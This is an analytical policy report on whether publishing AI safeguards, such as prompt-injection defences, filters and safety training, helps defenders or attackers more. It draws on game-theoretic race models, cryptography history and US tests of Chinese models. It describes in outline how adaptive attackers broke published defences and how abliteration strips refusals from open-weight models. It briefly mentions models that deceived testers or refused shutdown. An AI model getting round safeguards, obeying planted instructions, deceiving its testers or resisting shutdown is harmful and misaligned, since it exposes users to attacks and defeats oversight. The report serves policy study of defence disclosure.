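In their model, two states compete for a decisive advantage from a new technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may learn more in each period. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risking disaster, so a state can benefit from waiting. A disaster reduces each side's utility by 1, and losing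 the race reduces the loser's by *e*, which is always less than 1. Where several equilibria exist, Stafford and colleagues use the one with the lowest risk.

In one of the paper's examples, *e* is 0.3 and one state starts slightly ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Between those levels, the laggard waits.

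Suppose researchers publish a technique that cuts this risk from 21% to 16%. Each deployment is safer, but both states stop waiting because the higher risk was keeping them cautious. With the example's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from roughly 4% to roughly 17%. Cutting the risk to 8% would bring that chance down to about 9%, and cutting it to 5%, the lowest the example allows, would bring it to slightly above 5%, which is still higher than it was without the technique.

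Sharing safety knowledge is less likely to increase the total risk when enmity between states is higher. States that greatly fear losing will deploy the powerful version of a technology even when it is very dangerous, so making it safer reduces the risk without changing what they do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes more generally that risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of safety work when competitors aren't yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Safety knowledge helps if they already deploy them, or if it removes nearly all of the danger.

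A small safety improvement can therefore do more harm between moderate rivals than between bitter enemies, although in the same model greater enmity never lowers the total risk and often raises it. To judge a technique's effect, a publisher has to consider both how friendly the recipient is and whether it would use the dangerous system even without the technique.

On this reasoning, telling the Soviet Union about locks was probably safe, because it already had nuclear weapons in service. The case against helping Pakistan was stronger, if fear of losing control was what kept its weapons at low readiness.

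Catching up can also change how a rival behaves. In the model, a state that is behind but still has a fair chance of winning may deploy a technology it barely understands, especially if it strongly fears losing. If it catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful more safely. A publication that raises a rival's general ability as well as its safety could therefore make such a state less reckless. It could also increase the risk by giving a state that had no hope of winning a reason to rejoin the race.

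Stafford and colleagues recommend that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until the results substantially reduce the danger of powerful weapons. They also suggest working to make less powerful versions safer, so that states prefer those. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A leader that has already published a discovery can't offer it in such a bargain.

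These models show what the argument depends on, but they don't measure it. A government rarely knows whether a new system has a 16% or a 21% chance of causing a disaster, and its generals and ministers may disagree about whether to wait. Risk jumps sharply in the example partly because the choices are simple. A real state might deploy a system in a few places first, and the total risk would then change more gradually.

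### How far the comparison applies to AI

A protective technique for AI is often easier to transfer than an advanced nuclear lock. A developer can download a filter's code and run it the same day without meeting the people who wrote it, and they don't have to show anyone their most powerful model. This makes the main obstacle in Ding's theory much smaller. The recipient can also inspect the code for a hidden weakness, but a trained filter is mostly numbers that are hard to interpret, so some suspicion of the kind Pakistan reportedly had would remain.

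Some techniques still require practical know-how, such as where to place the simulated attacks when training a model against prompt injection. A bare description of an AI defence leaves out this know-how, as McNaughton's speech did. Publishing complete code gives everyone at once much of the kind of knowledge that the Russians could get only by working with American scientists.

A few leaders and officers decide how ready a country's nuclear weapons should be, whereas thousands of companies decide separately whether to let an AI agent read their e-mail or make payments. Commercial demand can increase the number of uses far more than fourfold, but protection can also improve much more than in the invented example. Judging by Chen and colleagues' results on the InjecAgent test, a defended model could encounter more than a hundred times as many planted instructions before the expected number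 of successful attacks exceeded the old level. This optimistically assumes that real attackers succeed no more often than the attacks in the test.

A company that had refused to use such an agent would start from zero successful attacks, so any use would increase the number. That doesn't make the defence harmful, because most failures of a commercial agent are limited and recoverable, and the company gets something useful in exchange. But a single failure with nuclear weapons could be a catastrophe that no added convenience would justify, so the same growth in use can be reckless for a system that advises on a nuclear launch.

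AI protections are also harder to separate from performance. A lock doesn't make a warhead more destructive and may delay an authorised launch, so Stafford and colleagues treat the decision to use PALs as a trade-off between military capability and safety. Some AI safety methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, make the system more capable. A rival would adopt such a method for its performance alone, and would then have a safer system and more reasons to use it.

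GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an online tool from an AI governance research organisation, raises the problem for AI as a whole. In its hypothetical example, a breakthrough makes many AI systems, though not all, act according to human values with relatively little loss of performance, and researchers tell every relevant company and government about it. Developers might then build safer versions of their existing systems, or they might build more powerful ones that they would previously have considered too dangerous.

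The case for publication is fairly strong for chatbots and office agents. Companies already sell these products widely, so a better filter will mostly protect uses that would have happened anyway. Military systems are more worrying. RAND warns that a somewhat safer but still unreliable AI system might enter military service and start a crisis. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had held back from using for fear of terrible mistakes but might adopt after a partial improvement. They advise waiting for a larger improvement, which is easiest when a technique applies only to such weapons. A general method for making models more reliable would improve both weapons and office agents, and delaying it would leave the agents' users exposed.

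## Does publishing a defence help attackers more than defenders?

Attackers can read about a published defence as easily as the people it protects. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) sets out a framework for judging which side gains more from published AI research. The paper mainly concerns research that could be misused, but the framework also fits defences, because an attacker can study a defence to find a way around it.

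### Five factors

The first factor is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. If they would, publication gives them little, while defenders may learn something new. For example, anyone who can use a chatbot can work out some of what its filter blocks by trying different requests, so the filter's design is never completely secret.

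Attackers must also be able to use what they learn. A fraudster may get nothing from a mathematical paper but a great deal from a ready-to-run program. Publishing the idea behind a filter therefore helps unskilled attackers less than publishing a copy of the filter they can practise on.

Publication can help defenders by bringing in more people to work on a remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe write that this extra help makes little difference outside a "Goldilocks zone" of difficulty, when the problem is so easy that its owner would have solved it alone or so hard that nobody can solve it.

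The last two factors are whether a good remedy exists and how quickly and cheaply it can spread. Both matter even though a published defence is itself a remedy, because once attackers find a way around it, somebody has to develop a repair and get it to everyone who uses the defence.

### Why AI may differ from ordinary software

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing flaws in ordinary software often helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers may well find the same flaw anyway, and the maker can usually write a patch, then distribute it online to millions of machines at almost no cost. Researchers commonly give the maker time to release a patch before they publish, though some governments have their own laws on reporting flaws.

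Shevlane and Dafoe object that people debating AI have borrowed this conclusion from software security without establishing that the same conditions hold. Sometimes AI exploits a weakness in people rather than in computers. A program that imitates voices, for example, exploits people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software patch can fix. Banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, but each bank has to change its own procedures and retrain its staff.

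A flaw in an AI model is easier to repair than human trust but harder to repair than most software flaws. A programmer can often find and correct the faulty line of code, but a model's developer usually has to rely on adversarial training, which leaves room for new attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers need specific examples of failure to train against, which is a reason to share attacks with them, though not necessarily with everyone.

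### The case for an open design

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Armies lose equipment and prisoners, so the enemy will probably learn the design eventually. The owner can change a key in minutes instead of spending years replacing the design.

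*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies the principle to AI. It concedes that hiding the design of an already strong system can make it harder to attack. But relying mainly on secrecy is dangerous, because the owner may feel secure without being so.

Publication also lets outsiders test a defence. Wasil and colleagues list the discovery of flaws by external researchers as one of the main benefits of openness. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) argues that secrecy can leave attackers knowing about a problem long before most defenders do, and that owners may take less care over a design nobody else will inspect. The paper treats these as claims about economics and human behaviour, not computer science, and offers the first game-theoretic models of the claim that attackers can learn of a problem first. If that is right, the benefit of openness depends on how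 testers, owners and attackers respond in practice, and they may respond differently to a flaw in an AI model than to one in a web browser.

### What the design tells an attacker

Kerckhoffs's principle works well for ciphers because an attacker who knows the design still can't feasibly guess the key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a thousand guesses have almost no chance of finding it.

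Many AI defences have no equivalent of a cryptographic key. A trained filter will misjudge some inputs, and an attacker only has to find one of them. Suppose an attacker who doesn't know the filter's design has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Knowing how the developer trained the filter might help the attacker guess which kinds of disguise its training data left out. If this raises the success rate to one in 100, the attacker needs only 100 attempts for the same 63% chance.

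These figures are invented, but real success rates can be much higher. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would produce that result. Bengio and colleagues also cite some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them.

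A company that runs its own model can limit an attacker's attempts by watching for suspicious requests and closing the account, so an attacker who needs 1,000 attempts may never get that far. But if the company has published the trained filter, the attacker can test attacks on a private copy as often as necessary and approach the real service only once one works. For a statistical defence, publishing the trained filter can therefore be riskier than publishing the idea or even the training method.

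More capable models aren't necessarily harder to attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that as AI has become more capable, it has handled more complex inputs and decisions, which create more ways to deceive it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, with ability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort and money that developers put into them.

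### How published defences have fared

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of attacks, which can't adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 recent defences against attackers who adapted to each design and spent considerable resources on getting past it. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a similar result from Zhan and colleagues, who in 2025 got past all eight of the published prompt injection defences they tested, each more than half the time.

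These poor results don't show that publication caused the defences to fail, because nobody tested secret versions of the same defences for comparison. Attackers who can learn from a system's replies also need access to the system more than a description of it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that used the defender's replies to revise its approach over hundreds of rounds. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, it eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself.

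Publishing the defences was also valuable because independent researchers would otherwise have had much more trouble finding out through tests that the near-zero figures were misleading, and other developers might have relied on them. Chen and colleagues' result for their own defence may also be misleading.

One set-up in the 2026 evaluation did hold. Ordinary software checked each of the model's replies before the user saw it, and no secret got through in 15,000 attacks. Its task was probably easier than that of most filters, because software can detect a known secret more reliably than it can judge whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous. But the result shows that some AI defences come close to Kerckhoffs's ideal. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that the defences that last tend to depend on something an attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. Publishing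 a defence like that gives attackers little help, and less than publishing one that depends on a model recognising attacks.

Combining several defences can also make publication less risky. The UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system it tested, but some took far more work than others. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in one system, but needed over seven hours and a new attack for another system released six months later. The institute credits such progress to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's filters and a training method from OpenAI. Both companies have described these techniques publicly, so a defence can remain useful after publication. The 10-minute case shows how much a published weakness helps an attacker when the system's owner hasn't fixed it.

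### When the attacker or the defender is abroad

A provider can report a criminal in its own country to the police, but a foreign attacker whose government tolerates or employs them has little to fear from a closed account and can open another. The threat of arrest deters these attackers less, so the defence has to withstand more attempts.

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can repair a filter once and users in every country get the new version. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so every organisation that runs a copy has to install the repair itself, and a malicious user will keep the old version. The UK AI Security Institute says such a user can also switch off any additional monitoring. A published repair can still protect an honest organisation from prompt injection, but it can't stop someone who controls the model from misusing it.

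Some defenders will also be slower than others. A ministry with two computer technicians may not notice that a repair exists, let alone test it on its own systems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists as one of defenders' advantages the ability to provide as much computing power as they can afford, but a poor country may not be able to afford much. A defence that works in English may also need more training and testing before it protects a ministry that works in Swahili. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that chatbots are more likely to behave harmfully in languages that are rare in their training data, many of them spoken in the Global South.

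The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but malicious users can't yet easily get it. At the end of 2025, the institute estimated the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. A country that needs two years to prepare would benefit much less from this buffer than one that needs three months.

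### One defence, two attackers and a small country

Suppose a rich country's ministry has developed a defence that trains an AI agent to ignore planted instructions, and uses it in secret. A small country's ministry uses an undefended open-weight agent to sort e-mail and prepare payments. Each ministry faces 1,000 attacks a year from a criminal group and 50 from a hostile state.

The criminals use ready-made attacks, which succeed 50% of the time without the defence and 1% of the time with it. The state designs its attacks for each target. It succeeds 90% of the time without the defence, 20% against a secret defence that it has to work out by trial and error, and 60% against a published defence that it can study. These numbers are invented. The table shows the total number of successful attacks on both ministries.

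| Decision | By the criminal group | By the hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| The rich country keeps the defence secret | 510 | 55 |
| It publishes, and the small country installs the defence | 20 | 60 |
| It publishes, and the small country does not | 510 | 75 |

If the small country installs the defence, publication prevents nearly all of the criminals' successes. The attacking state's successes fall from 45 to 30 in the small country but rise from 10 to 30 in the rich one. Publication harms only the rich country, because only its defence was secret, while the small country gets most of the benefit. The rich country may therefore refuse to publish if it cares mainly about its own ministry and worries more about the attacking state than about criminals.

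For the hostile state, the result depends on Shevlane and Dafoe's first factor. A well-equipped intelligence service might work out the defence without publication and still reach the 60% success rate. It would then succeed 75 times across the two ministries if the defence stayed secret, and 60 times if it were published.

For the criminal group, the second factor matters more. Its members may be unable to turn a research paper into a new attack, but someone more skilled could do so and sell them the attack. If that raised their success rate against the published defence above about 25%, the two ministries together would suffer more successful criminal attacks than under secrecy. If more countries were in the small country's position, that threshold would be higher, because publication would protect more people who previously had no defence.

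The small country depends mostly on the last two factors, a working remedy and the ability to install it. If it doesn't install the defence, it gains nothing and the rich country loses its secret. Criminals may also target the small country more often as other targets become harder, but the table doesn't include this risk. The small country also has to keep the defence up to date. If attackers find a way around it in March and the ministry doesn't apply the repair until November, the ministry relies for eight months on a defence that no longer works. By then, it may have let the agent send payments without anyone's approval because it trusted the original test results.

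## Do other countries use defences published abroad?

A published defence protects people in another country only if somebody there installs it or the developers of the models they use build it in. Chinese developers have clearly adopted some foreign methods for training and testing models. Their safeguards against misuse are less consistent, and American government tests have found large gaps in several Chinese models. Other countries share testing tools and provenance standards, but many rely on foreign developers to build defences into the models they use.

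### What Chinese developers have borrowed

The clearest case is RLHF, which trains a model using people's ratings of answers. OpenAI described its version in 2022, and a year later the first technical report on Alibaba's Qwen models described the same stages. Because RLHF also makes a model more useful, this shows that a Chinese company will adopt a published method that improves its product. It is weaker evidence that a company will adopt methods that only make a model safer.

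DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, gave a fuller account of its safety training in a September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. DeepSeek trained one reward model to score helpfulness and another to score safety, the second on 106,000 requests with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Meta had described using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for its Llama 2 models in 2023, but DeepSeek developed its own algorithm for training with the scores. The algorithm generates several answers to each request and rewards those that score above the group's average, so it doesn't need an extra model trained to predict the scores.

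DeepSeek also tested R1 on public test sets from abroad, including HarmBench and BBQ. It reported that R1 alone was about as safe as a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that the filter on DeepSeek's own service made R1 safer. The filter searches for keywords and sends suspicious conversations to a second model for review. Anyone who downloads R1 has to add a filter themselves.

Alibaba's filter, Qwen3Guard, is a similar mixture. Its English tests largely follow those of an American filter, but the Qwen Team added a middle category for content that only some services would allow. One version checks an answer while the model is still writing it, as Anthropic's filter does. That resemblance doesn't prove copying, because any company that displays answers word by word has a reason to check them that way.

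A model may pick up safe behaviour without its developer adopting any safety method. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek acknowledged that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it denied deliberately adding such answers in the last stage of pre-training. If some of those answers were refusals, DeepSeek's model could have learned to imitate them. So if a Chinese model refuses requests in the same way as an American one, researchers can't assume that its developer read the American company's papers.

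### What Chinese safety frameworks borrow

China's main official guidance on AI safety comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, after versions in 2024 and 2025. Research institutes and companies helped write it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says the framework isn't mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

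Some of the framework's contents probably came from abroad. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a South Korean commentary, describes an appendix on AI agents that recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, requiring human approval for risky actions, and revoking the agent's credentials when it is retired. The rule about permissions is a standard principle of computer security that American researchers set out in the 1970s. The framework also discusses models that deceived their testers or refused to shut down, and American and British researchers had already published experiments on both.

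Other parts of the framework reflect Chinese concerns. It lists threats to ideological security among the risks of AI, and it counts foreign export controls that cut off supplies as a safety risk in their own right. Chinese institutions also build on one another's work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, traces its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) to its earlier publications, including a safety framework from 2022.

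Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, works between the two communities. Its reports on AI safety in China describe rapid growth in technical research. In 2025 it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks from advanced models, with "red lines" that developers must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. These resemble the thresholds in safety policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, says in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

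Chinese specialists read foreign work. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), written for Fudan University, discussed that report within weeks of its release. METR, an American evaluation group, made its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* easier to use by issuing it in simplified Chinese and placing it in the public domain. But a company can read a framework, or even adopt its wording, without changing how it trains or tests a model.

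Chinese officials see a gap between guidance and practice. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the internet regulator's technical support centre says China urgently needs routine professional testing of guardrails, contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components. Methods for testing guardrails had been public for years by then, so China probably lacked staff, institutions or requirements more than knowledge. Requirements may now become stricter, since The Standard reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents.

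### What American tests of Chinese models found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests Chinese models for the American government. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow planted instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and stole login details.

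The table shows what CAISI has reported about safeguards and agent security since then. CAISI tested Kimi K3 together with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Model and developer | Report | Harmful requests | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528, DeepSeek | September 2025 | Responded to 94% with a common jailbreak | Followed them 12 times as often as leading US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | December 2025 | No result reported | No result reported |
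| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | July 2026 | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 tasks in developing attacks | Resisted all the public attacks tested |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Safeguards did not prevent attempts at hacking | No result reported |

GLM-5.2 did much better than the DeepSeek result might have suggested. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers planted instructions in e-mails, calendar events and documents, using the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation, but none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks that software repeatedly adapted to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American models.

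GLM-5.2's results on harmful requests were mixed. CAISI asked it 30 questions with an openly malicious purpose, such as how to sabotage a system, and then repeated them with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 complied with only a small share in either case, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. It also refused none of the ten tasks in which testers gave it tools and asked it to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a one in 18 chance of refusing none of ten.

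*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) similarly found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or to break into a simulated company network. It completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment gives no refusal rate for ordinary questions, so it does not show whether Kimi K3 is safer than R1-0528 in that respect.

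Some criticism of these reports is aimed at their politics. In NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objects to that label and says the report provides no evidence of back doors or malicious code in DeepSeek's weights. This criticism is a fair warning against treating weak safeguards as evidence of espionage, but it doesn't rebut the finding that a common jailbreak worked 94% of the time.

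A more serious weakness is that the comparison tested the models under different conditions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights instead of using the company's own service. CAISI couldn't do this with GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are private. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI says it tested the American models with the filters that ordinary users encounter and the Chinese models without any added filters. The result is realistic for a company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it without adding filters. It doesn't show how well the same model is protected on its developer's website, where a filter like DeepSeek's might have blocked some of the requests.

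The reports also don't show whether anyone used a published defence. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 against planted instructions with a method from abroad, or it may have developed its own. The change from R1-0528 to GLM-5.2 isn't a reliable measure of progress, because the models come from different companies and CAISI tested them with different sets of questions and attacks.

### Why a published method may go unused

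GLM-5.2's mixed results make sense if developers respond to what their customers want. Protection against instructions planted in e-mails is a selling point because a company whose agent handles its e-mail wants the agent to ignore them. Refusing to write an attack mainly protects other people, and may annoy a customer who has a legitimate reason to ask. The Standard gives an example from July 2026, when the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the forensic work.

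Developers also get more attention for capability than for safety. CAISI notes that Z.ai published its own results on coding tests for GLM-5.2 but none for safeguards or agent security. Publishing a better defence doesn't change this incentive. A law or a large customer that required test results might change it, but TC260's framework only recommends measures. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the internet regulator has preferred to update the framework each year rather than issue new binding rules.

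Even a free method takes computing power to run, and a company with few advanced chips may prefer to use them to serve more customers rather than to run a filter. Safety training also takes staff and computing time, especially when the developer has to check that it hasn't made the model refuse harmless requests.

Priorities also differ. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, so Moonshot AI had evidently worked to control some of its model's answers. A developer that must satisfy political rules at home may spend its limited safety budget on those first. Chinese experts also consider other dangers. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in the previous version of TC260's framework about abuse of open-weight models and loss of control over AI.

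Even if a developer builds in good safeguards, users of an open-weight model can remove them. In one method, known as abliteration, the user compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers, finds a pattern associated with refusing, and deletes that pattern from the weights. The method grew out of published research on how refusals work. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact, and calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

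Removal matters less for defences that protect the user. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack would want to remove a model's refusals, but a business has no reason to remove its protection against planted instructions. Publishing defences that protect the user is therefore more likely to produce a lasting benefit abroad, at least where developers release open weights.

### Countries that depend on other countries' models

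Many countries neither develop leading models nor compete with those that do. Their companies often use Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and can run on a company's own computers. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says that developers around the world widely use Alibaba's Qwen models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) warns that a British ban on Chinese models would fall hardest on firms that can't afford the largest American laboratories' fees. It also cites an estimate from the investment firm A16Z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The estimate comes from the firm's blog rather than a careful survey, but even a much lower share would make Chinese developers' safety decisions important to companies in countries such as Britain and Kenya.

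An American defence can reach such a company if Alibaba or Z.ai builds it into their next model, which protects all their users at once, or if the company adds it to the model it already has. Chen and colleagues showed that the second route is technically possible by applying their defence against planted instructions to Qwen models. But a start-up would need someone who can retrain a model, and many will run what they download unchanged.

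Tools for testing models have spread more visibly than safeguards. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. Inspect gives a model tasks, lets the model use tools if necessary, and scores the results, so that different laboratories can run the same test. CAISI, an American agency, used it to evaluate two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4. This is a clear example of foreign adoption, but the United States and the UK are close allies, so it is weak evidence about adoption in poorer countries.

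Singapore offers a testing tool called Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It combines standard tests with simulated attacks, and companies without a specialised safety team are meant to be able to use it. In 2025 Singapore also led a joint exercise with several governments to test models in ten languages, including Swahili and Malay. A ministry can use tests in the local language to judge whether a foreign model is safe enough to use, but it still needs somebody to fix any problems they reveal.

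Governments with testing institutes continue these exchanges. UK AISI reports that an international network of such institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practice, and Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure infrastructure for evaluations as a research topic. South Korea belongs to this group, and OhmyNews says that the country uses both American models and Chinese open-weight ones, and that its safety institute has worked with Singapore on principles for AI agents. But South Korea still has no national system for managing agents' identities and permissions, and may end up importing other countries' standards.

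Provenance standards have also crossed borders, mostly through products. American and British organisations, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, founded the group behind the C2PA specification in 2021. Leica in Germany, Sony in Japan and Samsung in South Korea have since built it into cameras or phones. People in a country with no AI industry can therefore get the protection by buying a device, although it helps them only if websites keep and display the provenance record. China has its own system with the same aim. Since September 2025 it has required visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files. A tool that reads one system's records may not recognise the other's.

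Language is a harder obstacle for filters. Qwen3Guard covers far more languages than most filters, so for some countries the most useful published defence may be a Chinese one. But a filter may not work equally well in every language it covers, and one trained largely on translated examples can miss local slang or insults. To check, a country needs its own test data, prepared by people who know both the language and the technology.

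Help of this kind is on offer, but governments disagree about how to organise it. Lianhe Zaobao's *网安与AI治理路线不同 美重伙伴合作 联合国中国倡全球协调* reports on speeches at a cybersecurity conference in Singapore in October 2026. America's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, favoured cooperation among trusted partners over slow global institutions. A Chinese official offered to share more information about threats from AI agents, and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called for help with basic safety infrastructure and for minimum testing standards. His proposal addresses the problem that publication alone does not solve, since a country may have the right to use a defence but nobody able to install it.

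### How much difference publication makes

Publication seems to have changed how developers abroad train and test their models. The evidence is good for RLHF and public test collections, and reasonably good for Inspect. It is much weaker for safeguards against misuse. Leading Chinese open-weight models still had large gaps in these safeguards in July 2026, years after the basic methods became public. Publication therefore has a real global benefit, but a smaller one than the number of possible readers suggests. For some defences, that benefit may depend more on money and regulation than on access to the paper.

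Researchers would need to follow a single defence to measure the effect properly. They could run the same attacks on models released before and after its publication, and compare developers who adopted it with those who didn't. The developers would have to disclose how they trained their models, since similar behaviour can come from independent work or from imitating another model's answers. Some adopters would have found the method themselves within months, so publication only saved them time.

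Evidence about users is scarcer still. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, but download counts don't show how many people added a filter, removed the refusals or never ran the model. Surveying companies and ministries that run open-weight models, and testing the systems they use, would provide better evidence of whether published defences protect anyone than another laboratory comparison of models.

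## What happened when governments restricted encryption and security research?

Governments have tried several times to stop defensive computing knowledge from crossing borders. The United States limited exports of strong encryption until 2000. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict tools for breaking into computers. In 2021 China restricted what researchers can do with the software flaws they find. The American controls probably kept strong encryption out of most foreigners' software for several years, but they didn't keep the methods from anyone determined to get them. The controls also left weaknesses that still endangered Americans in 2015.

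### American controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s most advanced research on it took place in secret at agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In 1976 two researchers at Stanford, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that presenting such work to foreigners at a conference could break the law on arms exports. Hellman went ahead with his presentation with the backing of Stanford's lawyers, and the government didn't prosecute him.

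The NSA then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes but not order them. It wanted to catch the rare paper that would expose American codes or help other states protect theirs. Many researchers took part, and the agency seldom objected. But one person could defeat the system by releasing a paper the NSA wanted withheld. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

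The rules for products were compulsory. The law treated encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. From 1992 sellers of mass-market software could get one quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that tests a million a second can try them all in under 13 days. A 56-bit key would take the same computer about 2,300 years, although in 1998 a purpose-built machine costing about $250,000 found one in less than three days. The limit left foreigners with some protection against ordinary snoops but little against the NSA. Netscape made a 128-bit version of its web browser for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

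Foreigners who wanted better encryption could get it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. The controls didn't apply to printed books, so PGP's supporters printed its source code, took the books to Europe and scanned them.

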